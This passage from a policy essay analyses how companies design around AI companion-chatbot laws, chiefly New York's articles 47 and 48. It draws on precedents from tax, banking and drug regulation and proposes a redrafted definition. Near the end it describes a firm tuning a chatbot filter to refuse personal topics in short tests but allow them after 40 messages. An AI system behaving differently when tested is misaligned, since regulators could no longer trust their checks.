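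The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted the law to protect only children under 13. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) points out that teenagers use the internet differently from small children and that federal privacy law already uses 13 as the cutoff. But Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16, so the narrower law would not have covered either of the best-known cases.

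### Joining the elements with "or"

When firms escape a definition by dropping one element, the most direct repair is a disjunctive test. Congress used one in 1987, when it made deposit insurance alone enough to bring most institutions under the banking rules.

California's employment law shows the drawbacks such a test can have. Since 2020 the state has generally treated a worker as an employee unless the company proves that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade. The company must prove all three, so it gains little by rewriting its contracts to give up some control. But the test also covered freelance writers, musicians and translators who did not want to become employees. The legislature exempted dozens of occupations, then added more exemptions within a year. Companies such as Uber and Lyft spent about $200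 million on a ballot measure that exempted their drivers from the test.

A legislature that joins the elements of a definition with "or" should therefore expect to spend its effort on exemptions, and each exemption may become a new way to avoid the definition.

### Exemptions that depend on what the system can do

The January version of article 48 exempted any chatbot offered solely for customer service. The final text adds that the chatbot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". It also exempts chatbots for efficiency, research and technical assistance, on the same condition. A firm can no longer qualify through its marketing documents, as it perhaps could under article 47.

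Banking law has long used conditions like this. A credit card bank is exempt from the rules for bank owners only if it confines itself to credit card operations, takes no demand deposits or small savings deposits, and accepts deposits at no more than one office. These limits make the exemption nearly useless to anyone who wants to run an ordinary bank.

New York's condition has two faults. The operator specifies the purpose, so a companion firm could specify "research assistance with personal relationships", and a conversation about a user's loneliness would then be on topic. The condition is also too strict for honest firms. If a customer tells a shop's chatbot that he wants to die and it gives him the number of a crisis line, it has responded on another topic. Read literally, the law would then deny the shop its exemption because its chatbot did the right thing. (The exemption for a business's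 internal tools has no topic limit at all.)

Tutors are the main useful product that the condition leaves out. A tutor that answers questions on any subject will struggle to qualify, and the Business Council warned that students who cannot afford private tutoring would lose most. A covered tutor can still teach and remember which algebra problems a student got wrong, since the limit on memory concerns only health, well-being and personal matters. CCIA therefore overstated the effect when it said the bill would "effectively eliminate" tutoring that adapts to the student. But there is a real loss, because the tutor may have to forget overnight that the student is dyslexic.

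Some young people also use chatbots for comfort. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Under article 48, a chatbot may answer a teenager who raises such feelings but may not bring them up again the next day. CCIA predicts, without estimating how many, that some minors will move to foreign or underground companions. That risk grows as lawful products lose useful features.

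### Letting a regulator add to the list

Drug law offers the closest precedent for updating a definition by regulation. When the United States banned particular synthetic drugs, chemists altered the molecules slightly and sold the results. Congress let the government ban a new substance temporarily while it completed the usual procedure, but each ban covered only named substances. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used that power to ban a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress's auditors later found that police encounters with those variants had fallen by about 90%. Encounters with fentanyl itself kept rising, so the wider definition reduced the redesigns but didn't end the harm. Scientists complained that the broader ban also made research on potentially useful compounds harder.

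Article 48 lets New York's attorney general add any design feature that simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or that is deceptive as to minors. This power could be used to cover "I've been worried about you all day" if the existing clauses miss it. The Business Council called the power a moving target "with no legislative guardrails", but the words "simulates" and "deceptive" limit it. For example, the first version also barred a chatbot from encouraging serious physical harm to other people, but the final text does not. The attorney general probably could not restore that ban, because encouraging violence need not involve companionship or deception.

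A better objection is that the law concentrates power in the attorney general's office. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the sponsor developed the bill with that office, which will now both extend the law and enforce it.

Rulemaking is also slow compared with software development. New York passed a law on addictive social media feeds in June 2024, and the attorney general proposed the rules for it 15 months later.

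Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, months before the state's chatbot act takes effect. One draft rule treats licensing a chatbot to another firm as making it publicly available. That rule is riskier in court than adding a feature in New York, where the legislature expressly told the attorney general to add features. The Colorado rule is open to the same objection that defeated the Federal Reserve's wider definition of a bank. A drafter who wants a regulator to update a definition should say so in the statute and specify which parts.

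### Counting affiliates together

American companies in the 1950s paid 30% tax on their first $25,000 of profit and 52% on the rest. A company that earned $1 million owed $514,500. If it split into 40 companies earning $25,000 each, the group owed $300,000.

Congress at first denied the tax allowance when avoiding tax was a major purpose of the split, which led to arguments about motive. In 1969 it decided to phase in a rule that makes companies under common control share one allowance, whatever their reasons for splitting. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, instead forbids a company to divide its services in order to stay below the size thresholds.

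Like the older American rule, Article 48 imposes joint liability only on affiliates that structured themselves to limit or avoid liability. The attorney general must therefore prove that this was their purpose, and the firm's lawyers will have recorded a different one. A common-ownership test would be easier to apply, but it would also group companies whose only connection is a shared investor.

An earlier version of the bill would have let injured users sue developers as well as operators. The legislature removed both private lawsuits and developers' liability but left in a definition of "responsible party" that the rest of the final text never uses. Leftover terms like this make it easier to dispute what the legislature meant.

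### General rules against avoidance

Tax law also has general rules that apply even when a taxpayer has complied with every specific one. Since 2013, British tax authorities have been able to cancel the tax benefit of "abusive" arrangements. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers when sensible people could disagree about whether the arrangement was reasonable. The authorities must also consult an independent panel before they act, and courts must take account of its opinion.

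A version for chatbots might read:

> If an operator designs a product or arranges its business mainly to avoid this law, and users face about the same risk as they would from a covered product, the law applies to that product.

The condition about risk protects redesigns that reduce harm, such as a confirmation screen that a lender adds to fall outside the definition. A lender that replaces free text with menus but recommends the same loans would lose the financial advantage of its redesign. If the clause raised that lender's chance of losing in court from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of the menus would rise from $0.9 million to $2.4 million, more than the $2 million cost of compliance.

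This repair makes the law less certain. A tax authority can calculate how much tax an arrangement saved, but a court would have to estimate how risky the product would have been in another form. Firms that never tried to avoid the law would still pay lawyers to confirm that they had not. American courts also hesitate to impose penalties under a rule that gave no fair warning. A legislature could reduce that problem by letting the regulator order future compliance, with penalties only if the firm disobeys. This would lower P, the firm's bill if it loses, so some firms would try the redesign and wait for the order.

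The anti-evasion clause must also state that it extends the law beyond its definitions. Otherwise, a court may limit the clause to what the definitions already cover, as the Supreme Court did with the Federal Reserve's power to prevent evasions.

### Duties that rise gradually

Until December 2014, someone who bought a home in England for £250,000 paid £2,500 in stamp duty. At one pound more, the tax rose to £7,500, because the higher rate applied to the whole price. Sales clustered at £250,000. The government then applied each rate only to the part of the price above its threshold, so a home at £251,000 cost £50 more in tax than one at £250,000. Buyers and sellers no longer had much reason to keep the price at £250,000.

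The same method works for size thresholds and other cases where duties can vary with a number. Every operator could owe a notice and a crisis protocol, and the amount of testing could rise with the number of users. The method works less well for features, because some duties, such as giving a crisis referral, cannot be scaled. A legislature can still attach each duty to the feature that calls for it, so that duties about memory, for example, apply only to chatbots with memory. A firm that drops a feature then saves only the cost of the duty attached to it. This makes the law longer, and a small operator may need a lawyer to work out which duties it has.

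### Control without a published test

A government can also make design-arounds difficult by not publishing a criterion. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

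Nvidia could build a chip with a score of 2,368 because the government had published a limit of 2,400. If officials instead decide which models to regulate without stating their criteria, developers have no known limit to stay just under. The government can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

But the unpredictability that makes such a rule hard to avoid also makes it hard to obey. A developer may hold back a safe model, or release a dangerous one because nobody objected in time. Developers also have good reason to spend money on lobbying instead of safety, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals alike. Discretion suits emergencies better than routine approvals. A government that keeps such a power could limit the harm by giving written reasons for each decision and making each restriction expire unless it publishes a rule.

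### Watching the perimeter

Legislators can find some gaps in a bill before it passes. To do this, Yew and colleagues borrow red teaming from computer security, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A legislature could ask a few engineers and lawyers to find the cheapest way to avoid a bill's requirements, looking first at its scope, then at its exemptions, and then at the categories that carry lighter duties.

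Once the law is in force, a regulator can look for signs that a system was redesigned to avoid the definition. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of avoidance.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A feature disappears in one state just before a law starts | Matched test accounts in two states | The firm is complying with a duty |
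| A feature returns in another form, such as a button that pastes old notes | App updates and help pages | Users asked for it |
| The stated purpose changes but the conversations do not | Store listings compared with transcripts | The firm is seeking new customers |
| Products or firms cluster just below a number | Specifications and company accounts | The number matches a natural size |
| A firm moves users or sales to a subsidiary or reseller | Company registers and contracts | Tax, or a new investor |
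| Harm reports rise for products outside the law | Complaints, crisis lines and hospitals | More people use those products |

The last sign is complaints about products that the law does not cover. Article 48 requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints about compliance. If staff discard the complaints about uncovered products, they will lose the best evidence that the definition has failed.

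Since 2019, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has published reports on its perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that don't. The FCA cannot change the perimeter itself, because the Treasury and Parliament set it. The reports describe activities at or outside the perimeter, explain the harm to consumers and what the FCA can do about it, and identify where the law may need to change. The FCA's chief executive also discusses the perimeter with a Treasury minister.

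"Buy now, pay later" loans show how slowly a reported gap can be closed. They fell within an exemption for interest-free credit repaid within a year in no more than twelve instalments. A review for the regulator recommended regulating them in February 2021, but the government did not legislate until July 2025, with a start date of 15 July 2026. Reporting a gap also reveals it to firms, although their lawyers will usually know already. The benefit is greater, because ministers cannot later deny that they were told about the gap.

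### Redrafting article 47

Article 47 needs repair most, because the crisis referral still depends on it. A first attempt might change "and" to "or" between its three traits and "designed to" to "capable of". That would cover a shop's chatbot that remembers a customer's shoe size. A better version starts from the situation in which someone needs the referral:

> (1) A companion chatbot is an AI system offered to the public that can hold a conversation about a user's feelings, relationships or personal life.
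>
> (2) A system is exempt if its operator offers it for a limited purpose that does not include such conversations, and it consistently declines to hold them when tested. Declining such a conversation or referring a user to help does not count as holding one.
>
> (3) The system's name, its marketing and the operator's reasons for a feature do not affect whether this section applies.

The duties to have a crisis protocol and to tell users they are talking to a machine would not change. The table compares the old and new definitions on products that caused trouble earlier, including Pia, the invented companion app.

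| Product | Article 47 | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Pia, with statements in place of emotional questions | Probably escapes | Covered |
| Pia, relabelled as a Spanish tutor | Arguable | Covered |
| A companion with no memory between sessions | Escapes | Covered |
| A general-purpose assistant | Probably escapes | Covered |
| A shop's chatbot that will not discuss a divorce | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same chatbot, giving a crisis line's number | Probably exempt | Exempt |
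| A mood diary with menus and fixed replies | Escapes | Probably escapes |

The definition can acceptably exclude the mood diary. Its users cannot type that they want to die, so a duty to detect such messages would do little for them.

The weak point is now the word "consistently". A firm could add a filter that refuses personal subjects in short tests but allows them after 40 messages. The regulator would have to test long conversations and keep changing its questions. A fixed pass mark would be clearer, but firms would tune their filters to only just meet it.

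Even so, the firms whose products pose the greatest danger would lose the most by escaping the definition this way. A companion firm that made its product refuse personal conversation would have nothing left to sell, while a shop that did the same would lose almost nothing and its customers would be no worse off.

The redraft also has drawbacks. It covers small developers of general assistants, who would have to build or buy software to detect suicidal messages. That software would examine private conversations and sometimes show a crisis number to a novelist writing a sad chapter. These drawbacks are tolerable if the law requires only a notice and a referral. If a legislature attached the duties in California's vetoed AB 1064 to the same definition, developers could stop offering general-purpose assistants to teenagers, so heavier duties would need a separate, narrower trigger.
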